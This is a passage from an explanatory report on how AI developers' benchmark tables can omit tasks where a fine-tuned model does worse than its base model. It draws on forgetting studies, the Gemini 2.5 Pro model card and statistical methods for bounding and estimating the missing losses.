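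The leftover may be smaller in practice, perhaps because models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of guessing again. Harmon and colleagues think training barely changed Intellect-2, which showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains. They found the same overall trends when they counted only items where a model gave consistent results across runs. Still, a forgetting rate of a few percent is weak evidence that a model has lost any knowledge.

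### Where the gains and losses fall

Harmon and colleagues' results vary widely with the kind of training. For three of their models, the table shows the percentage of items lost, followed by the percentage gained, after correcting for guessing on multiple-choice items. Llama 3.1 Instruct was trained to follow instructions, QwQ-32B to reason at length before answering, and OpenMath2 on a large collection of mathematics problems.

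| Kind of item | Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B), lost / gained | QwQ-32B, lost / gained | OpenMath2 (8B), lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 1.6 / 11.8 | 1.1 / 54.8 | 1.9 / 14.6 |
| Other mathematics | 7.3 / 19.3 | 1.5 / 22.5 | 17.1 / 6.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 24.2 / 6.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 2.2 / 13.8 | 24.8 / 3.6 |
| Common sense | 6.9 / 11.2 | 3.2 / 8.9 | 28.5 / 5.7 |
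| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 3.1 / 6.3 | 32.1 / 2.9 |
| Language | 10.4 / 8.9 | 7.9 / 9.7 | 20.9 / 7.2 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 33.8 / 2.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 49.9 / 0.5 |
| Overall | 10.8 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 10.3 | 28.8 / 4.2 |

Llama 3.1 Instruct's gains and losses nearly cancel overall, but it lost about 21 points on culture and gained 12 on multiple-choice mathematics. A selective table would omit its results on language, knowledge and culture. For QwQ-32B, the table would omit only knowledge and culture, and most of the remaining results would fairly show that the model had improved a great deal. For OpenMath2, the table would have only one row, showing a gain of nearly 13 points on open-ended mathematics.

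The category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two small tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and "Knowledge" includes counting objects. The losses in these categories recur across many of the models, but they don't show that training erases a model's knowledge of culture in general.

The training data seem to matter more than the training method. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between learning from worked examples and learning by reward. Models trained on a narrow range of material, such as only code or only mathematics, generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Small amounts of training did little harm. For example, s1.1-32B, which trained on a small set of worked solutions, lost 3.9% of items overall and gained 6.2%. On open-ended mathematics, it gained 32.2%.

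Larger models usually forgot less. When Qwen2.5 models were trained to follow instructions, forgetting fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The trend was less clear when models from the same family were trained on large amounts of code. Forgetting was 6.8% in the smallest model, 8.0% in the second largest and 6.4% in the largest.

These results are less alarming than much earlier research on "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones. Harmon and colleagues count forgetting of 10% to 20% as moderate and anything below that as low, and most of their models fall in one of those ranges. They suggest that earlier studies trained models differently from how developers do now. Their evidence does not support assuming that every omitted row hides a large loss. But even low forgetting can cancel the gains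 on a task. When the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters learned to follow instructions, it lost 8.0% of items and gained 8.9%, so its answers changed on about 17% of items for an improvement of roughly one point.

As in the medical study, some of the apparent losses come from how the models format their answers. Harmon and colleagues saw models trained on code put the correct answer inside a program, or give a number when the question asked for a letter. When they used another language model to find answers that the ordinary scoring software had missed, the most extreme results shrank but the trends remained. OpenMath2's results suggest a similar problem, since it improved on open-ended mathematics but got worse on multiple-choice mathematics.

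*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, traced an apparent loss of common sense entirely to the answer format. General ability stayed flat in two model families. A third still had a 3.2-point loss on Greek tests after the researchers fixed the format.

### What newer models change

The models in these studies are now old. Jeong and colleagues' base models date mainly from 2023 and 2024, and most of Harmon and colleagues' models derive from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. So the win rates and forgetting rates shouldn't be used as estimates for models released today. But the shortcuts that made the medical models look better would still work, because they depend on how people run the comparison. Gains will probably also still cluster in tasks close to the training material, since this pattern appeared in several model families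 and with several kinds of training.

More recent medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, found that medical training improved results on most of its health datasets. Not all of its comparisons isolate the effect of that training. For example, Baichuan-M2 beat its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, with an average win rate of 0.552 against 0.500, but unlike the Qwen model, it had also learned to reason before answering.

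*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher, respectively, in relative terms, than their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average in its tests. A buyer might therefore do better with a newer general model, even if the medical model improved on its base.

The benefit can also depend on the size of the model and on how people use it. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that medical training improved the answers of models with 7 billion parameters, but a model with 24 billion gave worse answers after it. The researchers suspect that their method of merging models was partly to blame. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical reviews. The language models that graded the conclusions rated MedGemma above the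 general model Gemma when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when both received the source material.

The broadest recent comparison is *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families on legal or medical data mixed with general data. It ran each version three times on material from 28 benchmarks and measured what the version could do, how it behaved by default, and how reliably it followed instructions.

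One of their legal models, based on Qwen 3 Next with 80 billion parameters, would look good in a selective table. It scored 0.4% higher than its base model on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but 16.4% lower on handling several languages. These are relative changes, not percentage points. A law firm with foreign clients would want to know about the drop in multilingual ability, which the usual English knowledge tests would not reveal.

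Thede and colleagues caution that not every change they measured is harmful, since some, such as the length of answers, are matters of taste. Training on example answers caused the largest losses. Training on people's preferences between answers did less damage and sometimes recovered part of those losses. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, they found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it lost, so a developer can't assume that a large model is safe from such losses. They also tried to prevent the losses by limiting how far training could change the model, but this reduced the gains as well.

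## How do selective tables come about, and how common are they?

In a full comparison, a fine-tuned model usually does worse than its base model on some tasks, so a long table with no losses is a reason to ask how the developer chose the tasks. A developer can produce a selective table without meaning to mislead anyone, through decisions that each seem reasonable. Nobody has measured how common these tables are, because outsiders rarely see the scores that developers leave out.

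### Ordinary reasons for dropping a task

The simplest reason is that an announcement has room for only a few results, so someone shortens a longer table and keeps the most striking rows. Suppose the legal company from the first section had room for four rows and chose the four largest gains. Those happen to be its four legal tasks, so the table would look the same as if the company had committed to reporting those tasks before testing. Readers could tell the difference only from a record of when the company chose the tasks.

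The way a developer wants to present a model also affects which tasks the announcement includes. A company that presents its model as a better programmer will show programming tests. Developers have a lot of choice here because benchmark labels are loose. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning or work by AI agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can therefore use a gain on a coding test to support a claim about reasoning, and leave out a loss on some other test as off topic.

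Developers also retire benchmarks that have become saturated, meaning that most strong models score close to 100%. Leaving these out makes sense when comparing a model with its rivals, but in a comparison with the base model it removes evidence of losses. If the base model scores 98% on a task, the fine-tuned model can gain at most 2 points but can lose far more.

The distortion is small if the developer applies the rule to every task. If the legal company dropped all tasks on which the base model scored above 75%, it would lose school arithmetic (−3.5 points), but also reading comprehension (+1.5) and instruction following (+0.5). The average over the other 17 tasks would be −1.1, close to the −1.0 for the whole suite. If the company dropped only school arithmetic as too easy, the average would rise to −0.9.

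Faulty tasks give a developer more opportunities of this kind. A developer who sees an unexpected loss will probably read through the model's answers, and may find that the harness marked some correct ones as wrong. The developer is less likely to check after an unexpected gain. Suppose one task in four has a fault that close inspection would reveal, whatever the result. If the legal company inspected only its twelve losses, it would discard three faulty tasks on average, and the average over the remaining 17 tasks would be about −0.65. If it inspected all 20 tasks, it would discard five faulty tasks on average, and the average result would stay around −1.0.

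Developers may keep reporting a benchmark after someone finds faults in it. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after the review. A developer could therefore cite a benchmark's known faults to justify leaving out a bad score, but still report the benchmark when the score is good.

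Copying the base model's scores avoids running it, but limits the table to tasks for which someone has published a score. This doesn't necessarily favor the fine-tuned model, because if the base model's developer published mainly its good results, those tasks may be unusually hard to improve on. The greater danger is that the fine-tuned model's developer can choose among several published scores for the same base model. *GardenBench* cites a Gemini model whose developer reported a score of 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while outside researchers reported 65.2%. A fine-tuned version that scored 68% would beat only the lower figure.

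Copied scores may also come from different test conditions. When Lin and Lin collected developers' published scores, they found 38 benchmarks with conflicting test protocols. A developer can cite such a conflict as a reason to drop a copied score that is higher than its own model's.

Competition makes all of these decisions harder to make neutrally. A developer who reports twelve losses will look worse than a rival who reports none, even if the rival's model lost on more tasks. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements are now as much marketing tools as scientific ones. Different people may also make the cuts at different stages, such as choosing the suite, preparing the technical documentation and writing the announcement, so most of the losses can disappear without anyone having decided to remove them.

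### Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025

Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a short account and a longer one can differ. The new version replaced one from March, though it was not necessarily fine-tuned from it. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), the announcement on Google's developer blog, gave two benchmark results: first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web apps built by different models, and 84.8% on VideoMME, a test of video understanding.

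The May version had a much higher WebDev Arena rating than the March version, 1499.95 compared with 1278.96, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new king of AI coding*.

Kilpatrick also mentioned that Google had updated the model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limitations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated three days after the announcement, has scores for both versions on 11 benchmarks:

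| Benchmark | March version (%) | May version (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 70.4 | 75.6 | +5.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 74.0 | 76.5 | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.8 | 63.2 | −0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.8 | 17.8 | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.0 | 83.0 | −1.0 |
| Global MMLU Lite (several languages) | 89.8 | 88.6 | −1.2 |
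| MRCR, 128,000 tokens (long documents) | 94.5 | 93.0 | −1.5 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52.9 | 50.8 | −2.1 |
| MMMU (reasoning about images) | 81.7 | 79.6 | −2.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 83.0 | −3.7 |
| Vibe-Eval (understanding images) | 69.4 | 65.6 | −3.8 |

The May version gained on two benchmarks and lost on nine, with an average change of −0.8 points. The card has a VideoMME score only for the May version, so readers can't tell whether the 84.8% in the announcement was an improvement.

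Many of the losses are small, and the table has no margins of error. But Google ran both versions with the same default settings and averaged several runs on the smaller benchmarks, so the comparison is better than most. If the two versions were equally good at everything and the results were independent, at least nine losses in 11 would occur about 3% of the time. *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605* quotes the commentator Tim Duffy, who combined benchmarks for recent versions and concluded that the May version's improvement at coding came with losses in other areas.

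The card describes the two versions as similar in many areas, with a significant improvement in coding. The announcement was mainly about coding, so its selection of results fits its subject. Google did publish the losses elsewhere, but someone who read only the announcement would not have learned about them. This mattered to existing users because Google redirected requests for the March version to the May version. Kilpatrick told them they did not need to do anything to get "the improved model". A company that used Gemini to interpret images would have had good reason to retest it.

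The choice of comparison model can also hide a loss. The card reports five safety measures as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the March and May versions of 2.5 both improved on all five. But the May version did slightly worse than the March version on safety violations across languages. Its violation rate was 1.87% below the older model's, compared with 2.14% below for the March version. Readers can see this only because Google published the figures for both versions.

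The card gives a reason for some of its gaps. Google tests its models for dangerous abilities in four areas, and for three of these the May version's column contains only "N/A". According to the card, the March version's results had made Google confident that the May version was unlikely to reach the thresholds for concern, so it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they know that these gaps do not hide bad results.

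### What developers highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues chose 11 developers for their standing on a public chatbot leaderboard and in Stanford University's annual AI report, then read the developers' 2025 release announcements. Of the 139 releases, 27 came without benchmark results, and the other 112 used 231 different benchmarks in total.

Of the 231 benchmarks in the analyzed announcements, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most common, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

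This pattern makes it easy for developers to choose which results to report, because readers have no standard list of tasks to expect. But it would also arise if every developer published everything it ran. Of the benchmarks, 28.1% came out in 2025, so developers could not have used them for releases earlier that year. Others test skills that only some models have, such as understanding video. If a benchmark appears only once, other developers may have had poor results on it or may never have tried it.

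The dataset can't separate these explanations, because Baack and colleagues saw only what developers had published. They also excluded model cards and research papers, since they wanted to study how developers present models to the public. Under their method, Kilpatrick's post would count as using two benchmarks, although Google's model card listed twelve. The percentages therefore describe what developers chose to highlight, but they don't show whether those results were better or worse than an earlier model's.

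Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that announcements include everything a developer tested, but they did not measure which results developers withheld. Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from their study. *GardenBench*, for example, cites it for the claim that developers don't disclose their weaker results.

WildScores, Lin and Lin's collection of 5,371 developer-reported scores, also has many gaps, with the 10.3% coverage mentioned earlier. It includes only benchmarks and models with enough scores to analyze, so coverage across all developers' reports is probably lower.

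They also assembled data from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares models. The data cover 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks, with scores for 64.2% of the combinations. The difference in coverage from WildScores doesn't show that developers hide results, because the company chose a few widely applicable tests, while the 148 benchmarks in WildScores include many specialized ones. Many gaps evidently have ordinary causes, since over a third of the possible scores are missing even from the data of a company with no model of its own to promote.

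### A survey of computer security research

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem more directly. Software that protects a program against attacks usually slows it down, and researchers who invent a new defense may fail to report this loss. They have to measure it by comparing the protected program with the original, much as a developer compares a fine-tuned model with its base.

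van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, examined 50 papers on such defenses from four leading conferences, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015. They looked for 22 flaws, which they called "crimes" as a deliberate exaggeration. Two people assessed every paper independently and had to discuss disagreements about eight of them. Four of the flaws concern missing results:

| Flaw | Papers affected, 2010 | Papers affected, 2015 |
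|---|---|---|
| Did not measure possible slowdowns | 8 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| Used part of a test suite without a proper explanation | 4 of 9 | 24 of 33 |
| Tested too narrow a range of settings | 1 of 16 | 6 of 32 |
| Gave an overall result without the individual tests | 2 of 8 | 5 of 30 |

The totals vary because some flaws were possible only in certain papers. For example, only a paper that used a standard test suite could leave out part of one.

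In a typical case of an unmeasured slowdown, a defense slows a program's requests to the operating system, but researchers test it only on programs that make few such requests. Their results would be correct but would omit the main slowdown. This is similar to testing a model fine-tuned for legal work only on legal tasks.

Reporting a subset of tests without explaining the choice is closer to a selective table. Of the 42 papers that could have had this flaw, 28 did, including 4 of 9 in the earlier year and 24 of 33 in the later one. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two years. Based on which tests were often omitted, they thought it very likely that the published averages understated the real slowdown. They also found papers in which the omissions did not seem to favor the new defense, so they didn't rank the flaw among the most serious.

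The researchers found no evidence of deliberate cheating and thought that most or all of the flaws were unintentional. The flaws were spread fairly evenly, and only one of the 50 papers had none. The researchers did mention that people who select conference papers often think authors cut corners because they are under pressure to publish. Some of that pressure came from fairly arbitrary limits, such as a rule that a defense should slow a program down by less than 5%. Developers of language models may feel similar pressure to show that a new model matches its predecessor everywhere.

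This survey is old, and its percentages don't apply to language models, but it shows that omissions can be very common in reviewed research without anyone setting out to deceive. The researchers could count the omissions because standard suites have a fixed list of tests. Developers of language models put together their own suites, so readers usually can't tell when a benchmark has been left out.

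### A test that found no significant sign of selection

If developers report the benchmarks that flatter their models, those models should seem more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this prediction. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula for a model's expected score is

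score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The researchers can fit this formula to an incomplete collection of scores, which allows them to estimate a model's capability from one set of benchmarks and then again from a different set.

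The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created since the start of 2024. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones. The two sets needed one benchmark in common to put their results on the same scale, so the researchers repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results.

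Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The leading models were improving by about 0.55 units per year, so this gap equals two to three months of progress. To test whether it could be due to chance, Ho and colleagues also divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark, and measured the gap between the two halves. The p-value (the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

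The result is evidence against a large and general bias, but the test was too weak to rule out a moderate one. The paper's account of the test does not include its power (the chance of detecting a true effect), but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random divisions follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. The test would then detect a true gap of 0.12 only about one time in five. For the test to detect it four times in five, the true gap would have to be at least 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress.

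These units can be converted into benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an extra 0.12 units of capability would raise a model's score from 50% to 53%. The gap that the test could reliably detect corresponds to 7 to 10 points, which is larger than many of the losses discussed in this report.

The test would also miss some forms of selection because it classifies whole benchmarks rather than individual results. If one developer publishes its score on a benchmark and another keeps a bad score private, the benchmark still counts as reported. If an outside tester has measured the second developer's model, its bad score even goes into the reported set, since Ho and colleagues used independent results as well as developers' own. They also avoided models that were heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, because such models could distort their capability estimates. This made sense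 for their main purpose but made optimization harder to find.

### Old benchmarks and missing scores

Some missing scores probably have an explanation other than selective reporting. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared Indian models with four of the world's leading models in August 2026. They found no published scores for any of the four on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. An Indian model, Sarvam-105B, had scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Since a less capable model did so well, the leading developers had more likely stopped using these tests than hidden poor results on them.

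Scores on newer tests support this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had a published score of 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, compared with 81.7% for Sarvam-105B. The change seems to have been gradual, since MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data for 2025.

Unflattering scores also become public. Agarwal and Jain, for example, list scores of 11.2% for Sarvam-105B and 64.7% for Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed.

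Saturation explains only the gaps on old benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain point out that a score may be missing because the developer did not run the test, ran it without disclosing the result, excluded it for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant to the model. They treat all of these as "not reported" because they can't tell the reasons apart from the public record.

### An attempt to estimate selection

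Economists have a standard method, introduced by James Heckman in 1979, for drawing conclusions from data that someone has selected. For benchmark results, one equation predicts the score and another predicts whether the authors report it. The method then estimates *ρ*, the correlation between the errors of the two equations. A positive *ρ* means that authors are more likely to report a result if it is better than expected.

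With such a correlation, the formula for the average reported score is

average reported score = predicted score + *ρ*·*t*·φ(*v*)/Φ(*v*)

Here *t* is the typical size of the unpredicted part of the score, and *v* is higher for results the authors were more likely to report. The ratio φ/Φ also appeared in the formula for lucky rows, which assumed a known rule for what the developer reports. When that rule is unknown, Heckman's method tries to estimate how strongly reporting depends on the results. If *ρ* is zero, the last term disappears and selection adds no bias of this kind.

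Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied a Heckman correction to Papers with Code, a public collection of results from machine-learning papers. For each kind of task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported results and recorded which of them each paper had used. The correction's two equations used the same two inputs, which were the dataset a result came from and how well the evaluated method had done on the other datasets.

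The attempt failed to identify the amount of selection. In 8 of the 13 analyses, the estimate of *ρ* reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine *ρ*. The remaining estimates differed even in sign. For a pair of image-recognition datasets, *ρ* was 0.87, which suggests that researchers preferred to report good results. For machine translation, it was −0.90, which would mean that they preferred to report bad ones. Howe presents these figures as a warning about the method, not as a measurement of bias.

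The missing element is what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether a result gets reported but not the score itself. Without one, the method depends on assumptions about the exact shape of the random errors. Howe simulated data with a true *ρ* of 0.9, and the estimate was 0.90 with an instrument and 0.14 without one.

Howe suggests that conference page limits could serve as an instrument for measuring selective reporting in research papers. A tight limit forces authors to cut results but doesn't change how well their method works. If they cut results without regard to the scores, the average reported score should be the same under tight and loose limits, so a higher average under tight limits probably means they are cutting their weaker results. Company announcements have no such limits, so measuring selection there would require a different instrument or the developers'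 records of every test they ran.

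## What can a reader conclude when tasks are missing?

Nobody has yet estimated how often developers omit tasks where the fine-tuned model scores below its base model, but a reader can still draw useful conclusions about a single table. Some require only a count and a division, while others require searching for published scores or running both models.

### Count the tasks the developer ran

Suppose a developer ran *n* tasks and printed the *k* tasks on which the fine-tuned model did not lose, with an average difference of *A*. Every omitted difference is negative, so the differences over the whole suite add up to less than *k* × *A*. Therefore

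suite average < (*k*/*n*) × *A*

The legal company printed 8 of its 20 tasks, with an average gain of 2.0 points. The other 12 were losses, so its suite average must be below 8/20 × 2.0 = +0.8. A loss on a 200-item task is at least one item, or 0.5 points, which lowers the limit to (16 − 12 × 0.5)/20 = +0.5. The actual average was −1.0. The printed rows give no useful lower limit because they don't restrict the size of the losses. If the omitted losses averaged more than 16/12, or about 1.3 points, the suite average would be negative.

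Medical researchers do a similar calculation when studies leave out results. *Effectiveness of interventions for hypertension care in the community*, a review of studies from China, found that 40% to 49% of the studies were missing relevant outcomes. When the reviewers set the missing effects to zero, the average reduction in systolic blood pressure fell from 13.7 to 6.9 mm Hg. Zero was a cautious guess for the reviewers, but it is the best possible case for a table that leaves out losses, because the fine-tuned model scored below its base model on every omitted task.

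The limit holds only if the developer reported every tie and gain. If the developer also left out some gains, for instance on saturated benchmarks, the suite average could be above the limit.

Without *n*, the reader can't even tell whether eight wins out of eight is an achievement. If the two models are equally good, each task has about an even chance of favoring the fine-tuned one, so chance would produce eight wins from 16 tasks on average. Ignoring ties, the same eight rows mean very different things depending on how many tasks the developer ran:

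| Tasks run | Chance of at least 8 wins if the models are equal | Suite average, if only non-losses were printed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | +2.0 |
| 10 | 5% | below +1.6 |
| 12 | 19% | below +1.3 |
| 16 | 60% | below +1.0 |
| 20 | 87% | below +0.8 |
| 30 | 99.7% | below +0.5 |

If the developer doesn't say how many tasks were omitted, the reader can sometimes estimate the number. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) describes how reviewers of medical trials can identify missing outcomes. *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias* (Williamson and Gamble, 2007) gives examples: a trial that reports deaths from one cause must have recorded deaths from all causes, and a clinic that measures one blood-pressure value usually measures both. Similarly, a developer who reports three of GLUE's nine tasks may well have run all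 nine. The reader can then estimate that six tasks were omitted, but this doesn't prove that the developer ran them.

### Work backwards from the printed average

The selection formula gives the average that a developer would print for any true difference, but a reader can't use it to infer the true difference precisely, because very different models produce similar printed averages. If a developer prints five tasks of 500 items each, with an average gain of 0.94 points, the formula implies a true difference of −1 point. But the average of five such tasks has a standard error of about 0.34 points, and printed averages within one standard error, from 0.6 to 1.3, correspond to true differences from about −3 to slightly above zero. Over that range, the share of tasks printed rises from 3% to 50%, so the number of tasks run is much more informative than the printed average.

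The reader also has to know how much the measured differences vary. For the company's printed average of +2.0, the formula gives a true difference of +1.6 if the standard error is 1.55 points, but only +0.2 if it is 2.4. Both results assume that fine-tuning had the same effect on every task. If the effects differ, the reader needs the spread of all the measured differences, which the selective table doesn't show. In the company's suite that spread was 2.9 points, and the formula then gives −1.1.

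Saracini and Held (2025), in *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta‐Analysis*, use the number of unreported results together with the reported values. In their simplest model, researchers report every result on one side of a threshold and none on the other. With the threshold at zero, this describes a selective table. If the measured differences follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reader looks for the values of μ and σ that maximize

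sum of log *f*(*d*) over the printed tasks + (*n* − *k*) × log Φ(−μ/σ)

Here *f* is the height of that bell curve at a printed difference *d*, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that a task shows a loss. For the eight printed differences and twelve omitted tasks, the best fit is μ = −0.7 and σ = 2.8. This μ is close to the real suite average of −1.0, although its standard error is about 0.9 points. The estimate would be about zero if the same eight rows came from 16 tasks, and about −2.0 if they came from 30.

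These estimates depend on assumptions the reader can't check. Suppose the model had lost 36.5 points on tool use instead of 6.5. The suite average would be −2.5, but the table and the number of omitted tasks would be the same, so the estimate would still be −0.7. The estimate also depends on why tasks were omitted. If the company dropped four of the twelve tasks for reasons unrelated to their scores, the calculation should exclude those four, which raises the estimate to about zero. Saracini and Held offer several models of how researchers decide what to report, because the right one is usually unknown.

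Williamson and Gamble go further and say that correcting the bias is impossible without knowing exactly how the selection worked. They recommend checking whether a conclusion would survive the worst case. For this they use a limit derived by Copas and Jackson, which depends on the share *p* of results reported. When every result has the same standard error *s*, the largest overstatement is

*s* × φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*))/*p*

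where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For the company, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 2.4, so the overstatement could be as much as 2.3 points, enough to turn +2.0 into −0.3. The suite average was lower still because, with this *s*, the calculation allows for luck but not for real differences between tasks. Williamson and Gamble also found in simulations that the limit was usually cautious, but that it could be much too low for a few small trials.

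### Look for the missing scores

Readers can replace some of this guesswork with published scores. The omitted results may be in an appendix, an earlier report or a model card, as with the nine losses that Google left out of its announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers may also have run the models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a public repository with results for more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The repository records whether the developer or an independent party ran each test, and some entries include results for individual items. Coverage is uneven, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. A reader will often find the base model there but not a little-known fine-tuned version.

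Combining scores from different sources can mislead. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% or 48.8% on MMLU, depending on the harness. If a reader took the base model's score from one harness and the fine-tuned model's from the other, the difference could be wrong by about 15 points in either direction. The reader often can't check the settings, since the platform that ran the model is unknown in 98% of the repository's entries. Official scores may be faulty too. On one reasoning test, a public leaderboard had recorded empty answers from a group of models and scored them as zero, but the models gave some correct answers when the researchers reran them.

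Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the software that runs the model as an agent moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Different prompts and sampling settings gave one model average scores from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, although differences of that size could be due to chance.

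A reader should therefore take both models' scores from the same tester and the same setup. If an outside tester scored both models 5 points lower than their developers did, the difference between the two scores may still be accurate. Developers' own tables often don't meet this condition. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that the developers reran the compared models under one setup in only 8.

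The scores that developers do publish seem to be mostly accurate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Reported minus Epoch AI's (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
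| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The reported scores are 0.7 points higher on average. None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss an exaggeration of 2 points. The Mistral figure also came from an outside tester, though the company endorsed the result.

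Larger disagreements occur. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings. Repeating the comparison on today's best models would leave little room for such a gap, since Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%.

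The comparison is a reason to trust the figures in the printed rows, at least for large developers on well-known tests, but it provides no evidence about the omitted rows.

### Predict the missing scores

A reader can try to predict a missing score from the model's other scores. The most developed method is BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built at Microsoft Research and describe in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). They compiled a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models. One factor is roughly general capability. The other separates coding and work with long documents from competition mathematics and web research by agents.

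BenchPress first converts each percentage score *x* to log(*x*/(100 − *x*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts a missing score as

overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The model's offset is how far its known scores are above or below the overall level, and the benchmark's offset is defined the same way. The model has two *u* values and the benchmark has two *v* values. BenchPress fits these values to the known scores, then converts the prediction back to a percentage.

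To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting the benchmark's average. In August 2026, the median error was 4.4 points on a larger collection of 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

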